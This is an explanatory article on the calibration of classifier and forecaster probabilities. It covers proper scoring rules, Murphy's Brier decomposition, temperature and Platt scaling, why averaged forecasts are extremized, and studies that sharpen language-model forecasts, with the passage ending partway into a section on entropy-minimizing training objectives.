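# Calibration of Predicted Probabilities Pushed Toward 0 and 1

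## What calibration is and how it is measured

A probabilistic classifier takes a case (an email, an X-ray, a sentence) and outputs a probability for each possible answer. The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often events happen. For example, among the cases given a probability of 0.8, the event happens in 80%. Meteorologists studied calibration long before machine learning existed, since anyone can check rain forecasts against the weather that followed. Many steps in modern machine learning move probabilities toward 0 or 1, some on purpose and some as a side effect. This is called sharpening, or extremizing in the forecasting literature. It can improve or worsen calibration, depending on the original probabilities.

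Calibration matters most when decisions depend on the predicted probabilities. Suppose a spam filter deletes mail, and deleting a wanted message is four times as bad as letting a spam message through. For an email with spam probability p, deleting it has an expected loss of 4(1 − p) and keeping it has an expected loss of p, so deleting has the lower expected loss when p is above 0.8. In general, the threshold is the loss from a false positive divided by the sum of the losses from a false positive and a false negative (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021, *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*). If the losses change, the threshold can be recalculated without retraining the model. This assumes that the filter is calibrated, so that four in five of the emails it gives a probability of 0.8 are spam.

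### Calibration, sharpness and resolution

For a yes-or-no event, a classifier outputs a probability f(X), and the outcome Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The classifier is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s for every value s that it outputs. This condition applies to groups of cases, so a single dry day after an 80% forecast of rain is almost no evidence about whether the forecasts are calibrated.

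When there are more than two classes, most research on neural networks considers only the class with the highest probability and treats that probability as the model's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect calibration as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p, where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right.

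Calibration of the top-class confidence is a weak requirement. A scan classifier might output 60% healthy, 30% infection and 10% tumour for each patient in a group where 60% are healthy, 10% have an infection and 30% have a tumour. Its top-class confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its tumour probability is too low by a factor of three. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes two stricter versions. Class-wise calibration requires each class's probability to match that class's own frequency, and full multiclass calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. The top-class version is the most common in practice, so the probabilities a "well-calibrated" network gives its second and third choices may still be badly wrong.

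A model is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than the fraction of its predictions that are right, and underconfident when it is lower. For a binary event, confidence is the probability of the more likely outcome, so a spam probability of 0.1 means 0.9 confidence that the email is wanted. If a quarter of the emails given that probability are spam, the model is overconfident, even though 0.1 is too low as a probability of spam.

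Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. They have no sharpness, which is the distance of the probabilities from the base rate (here 30%), regardless of the outcomes. A second forecaster who picks either 0% or 100% at random is sharp, but it rains equally often after either announcement. His forecasts have no resolution, which is the extent to which the observed frequencies differ between groups of days given different probabilities. A third forecaster, who announces 10% on exactly the days when it rains and 90% on the dry ones, has the highest possible resolution but is very poorly calibrated. A listener who learned the pattern could still turn his announcements into perfect forecasts.

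Sharpening raises sharpness by construction. It cannot raise resolution, because it does not sort the cases into better groups, and it does not lower resolution as long as different probabilities stay different.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution the outcome is drawn from, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. They treat higher scores as better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the newer literature treats the score as a penalty, so lower is better. The Brier score and log loss follow that convention.

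The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean of (p − y)² over all forecasts. To see that it is proper, let the event have true probability q and let the forecaster report p. The expected score is

E[(p − Y)²] = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not contain p, and the first is zero only when p = q. Hoessly (2025) notes in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that an error of ε therefore adds ε² to the expected Brier score, whatever the true probability. An error of 0.1 adds only 0.01.

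Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. With the absolute error |p − y|, a forecaster can get a better expected score by exaggerating. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.30.

The log loss is the mean negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Its expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting the derivative with respect to p to zero again gives p = q, so the log loss is also strictly proper. A forecast of 0.9 has a log loss of 0.105 if the event happens and 2.303 if it does not, compared with Brier penalties of 0.01 and 0.81. Unlike the Brier score, the log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. It is also the usual training loss for neural network classifiers, where it is called cross-entropy.

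### Ten forecasts, worked through

Suppose the spam filter has scored ten emails, of which five were spam, and that it used only three different probabilities.

| Spam probability | Emails | Spam among them | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |

The Brier score for these ten emails is 0.218, the mean of their squared errors. The emails at 0.1 contribute 3 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.84 to the total, those at 0.9 contribute the same, and the two at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each, which adds up to 2.18.

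That number mixes several things, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the forecasts by probability. Let group k hold n_k of the n forecasts, with stated probability p_k and observed frequency ȳ_k, and let ȳ be the overall base rate. Then

Brier score = Σ (n_k/n)(p_k − ȳ_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(ȳ_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

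The first term is reliability, the squared calibration error, so a smaller reliability term means a more reliable forecast. The second is resolution, the spread of the ȳ_k around ȳ, and it lowers the score. The third is uncertainty, ȳ(1 − ȳ), which depends only on how common the event is. The identity holds because the mean squared error within one group is (p_k − ȳ_k)² + ȳ_k(1 − ȳ_k), by the same algebra as in the proof above. The average of ȳ_k(1 − ȳ_k) over the groups is the uncertainty minus the resolution. The identity is exact when all forecasts in a group are identical, and approximate when a group is a bin holding a range of probabilities.

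For the ten emails, reliability is 0.4 × 0.15² + 0 + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.018, resolution is 0.4 × 0.25² + 0 + 0.4 × 0.25² = 0.050, and uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.250. The Brier score is therefore 0.018 − 0.050 + 0.250 = 0.218, which matches the value calculated directly.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive reading of these terms. Replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency of its group lowers the Brier score of the ten emails from 0.218 to 0.200. Reliability is the size of this reduction (0.218 − 0.200). Resolution is the difference between the score from always forecasting the base rate and the corrected score (0.250 − 0.200). In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), Bröcker proved that proper scores in general decompose into terms for reliability and resolution.

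A reliability diagram shows the calibration part by plotting a point for each group, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. The ten emails give the points (0.1, 0.25), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.75). Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. These points lie on a flatter line, too high on the left and too low on the right, which indicates overconfidence. Underconfidence gives a steeper line.

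In practice, classifiers rarely output the same probability twice, so researchers sort the predictions into bins and plot the average of each bin. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate this with 123 rain forecasts from 1920. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40% to 49% bin, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat too low. The plot alone does not show how many cases each point represents, so careful authors print a histogram of the predictions alongside it.

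The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. The filter made eight predictions with a top-class confidence of 0.9, of which six were right, and two with a confidence of 0.5, of which one was right. The ECE is therefore 0.8 × |0.75 − 0.9| + 0.2 × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.12. Computing it from the three groups of spam probabilities also gives 0.12.

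ECE depends on the bins, however. If all ten spam probabilities go into a single bin, the mean forecast and the spam rate are both 0.5. The overestimates at the high end cancel the underestimates at the low end, and ECE is zero. Narrow bins can inflate ECE, because each holds few cases and chance alone can produce a gap between the mean forecast and the observed rate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) encountered both problems when they compared 180 image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. For one family of networks, after recalibration, ECE had a nearly linear relation to classification error, but the number of bins determined whether ECE rose or fell as error increased.

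Ten forecasts are far too few to establish anything. If the true spam rate among emails marked 0.9 were exactly 90%, four of them would still include at least one wanted message about a third of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34). Murphy's terms have the same weakness when computed on a sample. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, they give too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could achieve.

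Taken at face value, the example still shows how miscalibration can lead to a worse decision. The filter deletes all four emails scored 0.9 because 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.8. One of them was wanted, so the loss is 4. Keeping all four would have let three spam messages through, for a loss of 3.

### Why a lower Brier score need not mean better calibration

A lower Brier score does not always mean better calibration, although popular accounts often say it does and the idea also appears in research. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the score as running from perfect calibration at 0 to complete miscalibration at 1, but adds that the score also incorporates accuracy. This description is defensible at the two endpoints, but the scores between them are not a scale of calibration. A filter that gives each of the ten emails a probability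 of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on them and has a Brier score of 0.250. The overconfident filter has a better score, 0.218, because its resolution is greater than its calibration error.

Hoessly illustrates this with simulations of 1,000 cases, with true probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. He compared a model that added 0.1 to every true probability with one that added or subtracted 0.1 at random. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176, but the first model's average prediction was too high by 0.095, while the second's was correct. The second model has lost resolution but is still calibrated except near 0 and 1, because its upward and downward errors cancel at the probabilities in between.

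Comparing Brier scores between datasets is even less reliable, because the uncertainty term changes with how common the outcome is. In another of Hoessly's simulations, a model of osteoporosis whose predictions were off by 0.1 scored better (0.064) than a model that gave each person's exact probability of smoking (0.168). In the survey data behind the simulation, 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26.3% smoked.

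*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) concludes that the Brier score can serve only for relative assessment of calibration. Even this works only if the models being compared have equal resolution. One common case meets this condition, which is when a step changes a single model's probabilities but keeps different ones different. Resolution and uncertainty then do not change, so the whole change in the Brier score on the same cases comes from calibration.

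### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a neural network outputs a raw number, the logit, which can take any value. For a binary event with probability p, the logit is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.10 for 0.75, 2.20 for 0.9 and 4.60 for 0.99. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts a logit z to a probability.

With several classes, there is one logit per class. The softmax function converts these logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and no finite logits give a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

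Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The formula is −Σ p ln p, summed over the classes. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 0.693, a 90/10 split has 0.325, and certainty has zero. The formula does not use the actual outcomes, so a model can lower the entropy of its predictions without becoming right more often. For a calibrated binary classifier, the average entropy equals the average log loss. The ten spam forecasts have a log loss of 0.662, much higher than the 0.399 average entropy that would be expected if they were calibrated.

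Recalibration is the standard remedy. It uses labelled cases that the finished model did not train on to fit a map from the model's scores to the observed frequencies, leaving the model itself unchanged. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution.

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for an older type of classifier, replaces the logit z with az + b before applying the sigmoid. Fitting a and b is a small logistic regression on the held-out cases. The number a stretches or compresses the logits, and b shifts them all by the same amount, which helps if the model consistently gives the event too much or too little probability.

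Temperature scaling is simpler still. It divides all logits by a single positive number T, chosen to minimise the log loss on held-out cases. A T above 1 softens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them, but neither changes the predicted class. For the spam filter, the best T on the ten emails is exactly 2. Halving a logit of 2.20 gives 1.10, so 0.9 becomes 0.75, 0.1 becomes 0.25, and 0.5 stays the same. The Brier score drops to 0.200 and the log loss to 0.588, which now equals the average entropy. The result is this neat because of the example, but Guo and colleagues found that real networks often come close to it.

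### Neural networks since 2017

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on binary tasks. Guo and colleagues later found that this no longer held, and their paper made the overconfidence of neural networks a research subject. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet, a much older and less accurate five-layer network. Most of the image and text classifiers they tested had ECEs between 4% and 10%. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.26%, and on the image tasks it generally beat calibration methods with many more parameters.

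Training on a proper score such as log loss can still produce overconfident networks, because log loss guarantees calibration only at its minimum with unlimited data. A large network on a finite training set soon classifies nearly every training example correctly, and after that the loss can keep falling only if the network becomes more confident. Guo and colleagues observed this late in training, when log loss on test images got worse even as the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They also found that greater depth and width, less weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) were associated with worse calibration, but they did not claim that these caused it.

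Four years later, Minderer and colleagues found no general trend for more accurate networks to be more overconfident. Two of the newest designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the best calibrated of the 180 models they studied, and neither uses convolutions, the sliding filters of earlier image networks. Differences in model size and amount of pretraining could not fully explain why some model families were better calibrated than others, so the researchers suspected the architecture but could not prove it.

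Some more recent image models err in the opposite direction. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found all three underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. This calibration ranking did not hold on four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks of either generation were better calibrated than transformers, so it would be rash to generalise that newer models are underconfident, as it was to make the earlier generalisation.

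Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. The model had been underconfident, so the correction had to sharpen its probabilities, with a fitted temperature below 1. Such corrections helped the newer models on ordinary and mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs, but the benefit shrank quickly as the corruption got worse. On heavily corrupted photographs, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and the models' original underconfidence had partly offset this. Hekler and colleagues report that temperature scaling left EVA's ECE 0.018 higher than no correction at the second-worst level of corruption, and 0.034 higher at the worst.

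## Sharpening as a transformation of finished probabilities

The most direct way to sharpen a forecast is to pass the finished probability through a fixed formula, without retraining the model or looking at the case again. For a yes-or-no event with forecast p, the usual formula is the power transformation:

t(p) = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

The transformation raises the probabilities of the two outcomes to the power a, then rescales them to sum to 1. With a = 2, a forecast of 0.6 becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.692, and a forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988. Values of a above 1 sharpen forecasts, and values between 0 and 1 soften them. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 stay the same in either case.

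### The link to temperature and Platt scaling

Dividing t(p) by 1 − t(p) gives (p/(1 − p))^a, so the transformation raises the odds to the power a. Taking logarithms turns this into

logit t(p) = a × logit p.

Multiplying the logit by a is the same as dividing it by a temperature T = 1/a, so the power transformation is equivalent to temperature scaling, and a = 2 corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. The transformation is also equivalent to Platt scaling with the offset b set to zero.

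Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the formula to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test forecasts. He fitted the parameter *a* to a forecaster's record, and a calibrated forecaster should get a value of 1. A value above 1 means that the probabilities have the right pattern but "do not vary enough", and a value below 1 means that they vary too much. Medical researchers still use versions of his test. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, trace the formula's use in research on human judgement back at least to Karmarkar in 1978.

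With more than two classes, the transformation raises each class probability to the power a and divides each result by their sum. Mattei and Loureiro show that this gives the same probabilities as multiplying the network's logits by a before the softmax. Anyone who has a model's full list of probabilities can therefore change its temperature without access to its logits. As a grows, the probability of the most likely class approaches 1, and as a approaches 0, all the classes become equally likely.

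In language models, temperature is a setting that controls how random the generated text is by changing the probabilities of the next word or word fragment. Sharpening a forecast is a separate operation. If a model answers a question about the future with "70%", sharpening that forecast means applying the formula to the number 0.7.

### Why the same step can damage or repair calibration

Suppose an event happens in 60% of one group of cases and 90% of another group of the same size. A forecaster who gives exactly these probabilities is calibrated. Sharpening with a = 2 changes the forecasts to 0.692 and 0.988, but the event still happens 60% and 90% of the time.

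Sharpening leaves the predicted outcome at "yes" for every case, so accuracy stays at 0.75. Average confidence rises from 0.75 to 0.84, and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.09. For calibrated forecasts, the expected Brier score increases by the average squared change in probability, (t(p) − p)². Here that is (0.092² + 0.088²)/2 = 0.008, which raises the score from 0.165 to 0.173, while resolution stays the same.

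The table gives the results for several values of a, always starting from the calibrated forecasts.

| a | Forecast where the rate is 0.6 | Forecast where the rate is 0.9 | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.177 | 0.538 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.165 | 0.499 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.988 | 0.173 | 0.572 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.835 | 0.9998 | 0.198 | 0.854 | 0.167 |

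The first row describes an underconfident forecaster, who says 0.551 and 0.75 when the rates are 0.6 and 0.9. Applying a = 2 to her forecasts moves them to the second row and makes them perfectly calibrated. Applying a = 2 to a forecaster already in the second row does the damage just described. The formula is the same in both cases, so only the outcomes can distinguish the two forecasters.

At a = 2, the two groups contribute about equally to the increase in Brier score, but the group at 0.988 accounts for most of the increase in log loss. This is because one case in ten in that group has the opposite outcome to the one predicted, and each of these cases has a log loss of 4.4.

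With labelled outcomes, one can tell whether to sharpen or soften forecasts by comparing their log loss with their average entropy. Mattei and Loureiro show that the slope of the log loss with respect to a equals the log loss minus the average entropy, all divided by a. If the log loss is lower than the entropy, a little sharpening reduces the loss. The underconfident forecaster has a log loss of 0.538 and an average entropy of 0.625, so she should sharpen. Calibrated forecasts sharpened with a = 2 have a log loss of 0.572 and an average entropy of only 0.342, so they need softening.

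The log loss is also a convex function of a, which makes fitting easy. It has a single minimum as long as the model gets at least one labelled case wrong. If the model gets every labelled case right, the log loss keeps falling as a grows, and the fitted transformation makes every forecast certain. That is appropriate if the labels can be predicted without error, but a model can also get every case in a small sample right by luck. Mattei and Loureiro suggest limiting a to at most 1 as a safeguard, but this rules out sharpening, and Hekler and colleagues tested an underconfident image model, ConvNeXt, that needed it.

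### What temperature scaling preserves

Temperature scaling keeps the predicted class because a positive value of a never changes the order of the classes within a case. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that Guo and colleagues also tested, can change the predicted class because it multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds an offset for each class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method in this linear family that never changes the predicted class. They also prove that raising the temperature always raises the entropy of a classifier's prediction, and that the result is the closest distribution to the original, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, among those with the new entropy.

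For binary forecasts, the power transformation also preserves the order of the cases by probability, so AUROC cannot change. Decisions can still change. With a fixed cut-off of 0.65, a forecast of 0.6 is below the cut-off before sharpening and above it after sharpening raises it to 0.692.

With three or more classes, the order of the classes within each case is safe, but the order of the cases by their top probability is not. Suppose a model gives one image the probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and another (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). The model is more confident about the first image. At a = 3 the probabilities become

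- (0.515, 0.485, 0.000) for the first image, and
- (0.542, 0.229, 0.229) for the second,

so the model is now more confident about the second. The first image has a strong rival for the top class, and raising both probabilities to a power barely separates 0.50 from 0.49. In the second image the top class is a third more likely than either rival, and this advantage grows quickly. The two images swap places at a of about 2.6.

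Changing the temperature can therefore change how a model's predictions rank by confidence. If a hospital sends a radiologist the tenth of its scans with the least confident predictions, a change of temperature can alter which scans she sees, even though every predicted diagnosis stays the same.

### Why averages of forecasts are underconfident

Forecasters who combine several people's probabilities often sharpen the average on purpose. Baron and colleagues found that values of *a* above 1 improved the Brier score of combined forecasts of international events. This surprised them, because the best-known human bias is overconfidence, which softening should correct. They give two explanations for why sharpening helped.

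One reason averaged forecasts need sharpening is noise near the ends of the scale. Suppose the best possible forecast for an event is 0.9, but people's judgements scatter around it. An error can raise a forecast by at most 0.1 but lower it by as much as 0.9. Three forecasters whose log odds are spread evenly around the right value might say 0.55, 0.90 and 0.985. Their average is 0.81, which is too low even though their errors cancel out on the log-odds scale. Raising the odds of that average to a power of about 1.5 brings it back to 0.9. The median of the three is already 0.9, so this noise cannot explain why medians also need sharpening, as Baron and colleagues found.

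Their second explanation is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. A sensible person with strong but incomplete evidence moves her forecast toward 0.5, since the facts she is missing might point the other way. This caution can make her own forecasts better calibrated, but the group knows more than she does, and averaging the forecasts leaves everyone's caution in place. In a simple Bayesian model, incomplete information multiplies each forecaster's log odds by some c below 1, and sharpening with a = 1/c reverses this. Incomplete information affects the median as much as the mean, so comparing the best a for each shows, in principle, how much of the underconfidence comes from noise and how much from missing information.

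Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate the second effect with coins. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a flip come up heads, and each correctly gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. The best combined forecast is also 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips. The forecasters report the same probabilities in both cases, so no formula can give the right answer without an assumption about what information they share.

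When forecasters see separate flips, averaging their forecasts breaks calibration. Each forecaster is calibrated, giving a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed after heads and 0 after tails. When both flips are heads, the average is 2/3, but the coin is two-headed 80% of the time. When one flip is heads and the other is tails, the average is 1/3, but the coin is certainly fair. Both averages are too close to 0.5. The power transformation with a = 2 turns 2/3 into exactly 4/5, but it turns 1/3 into 1/5 instead of 0. A single value of a can therefore improve the average forecast without making it optimal.

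Satopää and colleagues build a model in which each forecaster uses some fraction of all the relevant information. The model gives the factor by which to multiply the average forecast's distance from 0.5 on the probit scale, which resembles the log-odds scale. For two forecasters who each use 30% of the information, the typical factor is 2.6 if they share none of what they use, 1.5 if they share half of it, and 1 if they share all of it. The factor varies widely from question to question, and for some questions it is below 1. When the forecasters' information differs, moving the average slightly away from 0.5 is more likely to help than to hurt.

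### When to soften the average instead

Overconfident forecasters are the simplest exception. Baron and colleagues later found cases in which the best a was below 1, presumably because the individual judgements were so extreme that averaging did not pull them far enough toward the middle.

How far to sharpen a combined forecast also depends on how much evidence the experts share. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of evidence: what everyone knows, including the person combining the forecasts; what each expert knows privately; and what all the experts know but the person combining the forecasts does not. Agreement between experts with private evidence justifies a more extreme forecast. Agreement based on evidence they all share justifies much less sharpening, and in some cases the best combined forecast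 is less extreme than the average. Even with private evidence alone, softening is right for a sizeable range of forecasts in one of the paper's models. This is compatible with the general result that averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident, because that result holds on average over all the forecasts, not for every combination of them. Lichtendahl and colleagues point out that statistical models often share evidence, since models trained on the same data tend to pick up the same features.

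Their third condition concerns what counts as extreme. It rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is a bolder claim than a 30% forecast. The power transformation pushes probabilities away from 50%, so it moves the 40% forecast down toward the base rate. In such cases, pushing a probability toward 0 makes the forecast less sharp.

For rare events, a formula centred on 0.5 can move a combined forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose two experts each forecast 40% for Phoenix, using evidence that is independent given the actual weather. The base rate corresponds to odds of 1/9, and each expert's evidence raised the odds to 2/3, a factor of 6. Together, the two pieces of evidence raise the odds by a factor of 36, to 4, which is a probability of 80%. The power transformation with a = 2 instead lowers the average forecast from 40% to 31%. Getting 80% requires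 doubling the distance between the forecast's logit and the base rate's logit, which is Platt scaling with a = 2 and b equal to minus the logit of the base rate.

### Sharpening the forecasts of language models

Language models can forecast political and economic events by searching the news and stating a probability, and their developers have borrowed extremizing from research on human forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which OpenAI's o3 model produces ten separate forecasts for each question. Another agent investigates the disagreements between them, and a final step multiplies the logit of the result by √3 (about 1.73), which turns 0.6 into 0.67 and 0.85 into 0.95. The researchers took √3 from earlier theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden rather than fitting a value to their own questions, to avoid tailoring the system to the test.

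They sharpen forecasts because language models hedge. They suspect that training on human feedback causes the hedging, but do not test this. In one of their examples, o3 forecast whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, so o3 estimated that the chance of its being broken was tiny, but it still lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to cover unknowns. Their other example is weaker evidence of hedging, because the model gave a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would rise, and the index had historically risen in about 61% of months. The index did rise, but a single rise does not show that 60% was too low.

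On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, the average of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140, and the sharpened version improved this to 0.1076. Some of this gain may come from the agent that resolves disagreements, since 0.1076 is also the score of the complete system, and that agent alone had brought the score to 0.1125. But a version that averaged the log odds and multiplied them by √3, without the agent's help, scored 0.1085, so most of the improvement seems to come from sharpening. The best coefficient for these questions, chosen after the fact, was 2.27. For the superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record who answered the same questions, it was 1.72, so their combined forecasts were also underconfident.

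A newer study by an overlapping team found the opposite. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same √3 to forecasts from GPT-5.1, again with access to news search, on 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. The Brier score got worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They did not test whether chance could explain the difference.

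The most plausible explanation is that the two studies sharpened different kinds of forecast. In the newer study, the score of 0.1517 is for a single forecast per question, although an appendix describes the input as an ensemble mean. A single forecast includes random variation that averaging largely removes. In Yuan and colleagues' data, averaging ten forecasts lowered the Brier score by 0.010. If the forecasts were independent, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.11 among forecasts for the same question, compared with about 0.07 for o3 in the earlier study. Random variation pushes some forecasts closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence warrants. This offsets hedging, and sharpening then magnifies the variation. Yuan and colleagues do not report a score for a sharpened ten-forecast average, which would test this explanation directly.

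GPT-5.1 may also hedge less than o3. The prompt stated that the model was a well-calibrated forecaster and that the scoring penalised overconfidence. If this made the model more cautious, sharpening should have helped more, so the prompt can explain the result only if it left the model fairly well calibrated. The questions also differed, and Yuan and colleagues gave the 243 questions from prediction markets the same total weight as the 1,344 from other datasets.

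The worse score could also result from mild underconfidence that √3 overcorrected, so it does not prove that GPT-5.1 was overconfident. For example, a forecaster who says 0.862 for events that happen 90% of the time is underconfident, and multiplying her logit by 1.2 would correct her. Multiplying it by √3 instead gives 0.960, which is further from 0.9 than her original forecast. Even for perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, multiplying the logits by √3 would increase the Brier score by about 0.007, nearly three times the increase that Yuan and colleagues observed. A fitted coefficient or a reliability diagram would show whether GPT-5.1 was underconfident or overconfident, but they report neither.

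Sharpening also made the forecasts less consistent with each other. Yuan and colleagues asked the model about each event and about its opposite, and the two probabilities often failed to sum to 1. After sharpening, the average squared gap grew by 61%. For example, sharpening raises 0.7 to 0.81 but leaves 0.5 unchanged, so the sum of that pair moves further from 1. When an event has three equally likely outcomes, sharpening each correct forecast of 1/3 separately lowers it to 0.23, and the three no longer sum to 1. The multi-class version of the formula avoids this by rescaling all the probabilities together.

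### Fitting the correction, and what it can undo

Labelled outcomes remove the need to guess a coefficient. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave language models a biological hypothesis and up to 16 experimental results, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true, so always answering 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but neither had a Brier score significantly better than 0.25 because poor calibration cancelled the benefit of their useful resolution.

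Fitted Platt scaling brought the original models' calibration close to that of language models that Igoe and colleagues had trained specifically for the task. It left AUROC unchanged because an increasing transformation preserves the order of the predictions. The trained models still ranked outcomes better, with an AUROC of up to 0.820, which recalibrating the original models could not have achieved.

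Igoe and colleagues describe the original models as underconfident, but the models' probabilities were too low overall rather than too close to 0.5, as o3's were. Hypotheses turned out to be true more often than the stated probabilities implied. The power transformation alone cannot correct this. If a model says 0.4 for hypotheses that are true 70% of the time, no positive a will move 0.4 above 0.5, but the offset b in Platt scaling can. For a model that says 0.1 and 0.4 when the true rates are 0.3 and 0.7, the exact correction is a = 0.95 and b = 1.23, which is almost entirely a shift. Multiplying this model's logits by √3 would have made its calibration worse by lowering both probabilities further.

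The coefficients also have to come from similar cases. Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.1071 when they fitted Platt scaling to other questions from the same benchmark. It scored 0.1104 when they used an older set of forecasting questions, which was worse than the 0.1076 from the fixed √3. Fitting helps only if the new forecasts are wrong in the same way as the old ones. Hekler and colleagues found with corrupted photographs that a fitted temperature can otherwise do harm.

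Sharpening by a known power is completely reversible for binary forecasts. For example, taking the square root of the odds turns sharpened probabilities of 0.692 and 0.988 back into 0.6 and 0.9. With several classes, sharpening can still be reversed if the whole list of probabilities was kept, but not from the top probability alone. Sharpening changed the top probabilities of the two images above from 0.50 and 0.40 to 0.515 and 0.542, reversing their order, and no increasing function of the top probability can restore the original order.

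Reversal also fails if different forecasts have become identical. A system that stores probabilities to two decimal places records both 0.996 and 0.9999 as 1.00, although the first implies 40 times as many failures as the second. Recalibration can replace 1.00 with the average success rate of all the cases stored that way. This restores calibration for the group but does not recover which cases were riskier.

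## Training objectives whose best answer is too extreme

A model can also learn to give extreme probabilities during training, without a later sharpening step. Expected log loss and expected Brier score are lowest when the reported probability equals the true probability. Some other common objectives have their optimum closer to 0 or 1 than the true probability, and a model that reaches it is overconfident however much data it has seen. One way to check an objective is to write its expected value for an event with true probability q as a function of the reported probability p, then find the best p.

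### Log loss plus an entropy term

Unlabelled examples are often much easier to collect than labelled ones. The entropy of a prediction can be computed without a label, so Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed training on both kinds of example. The model fits the labelled examples as usual and also lowers the entropy of its predictions on the unlabelled ones, with a weight λ that sets the strength of the entropy term.

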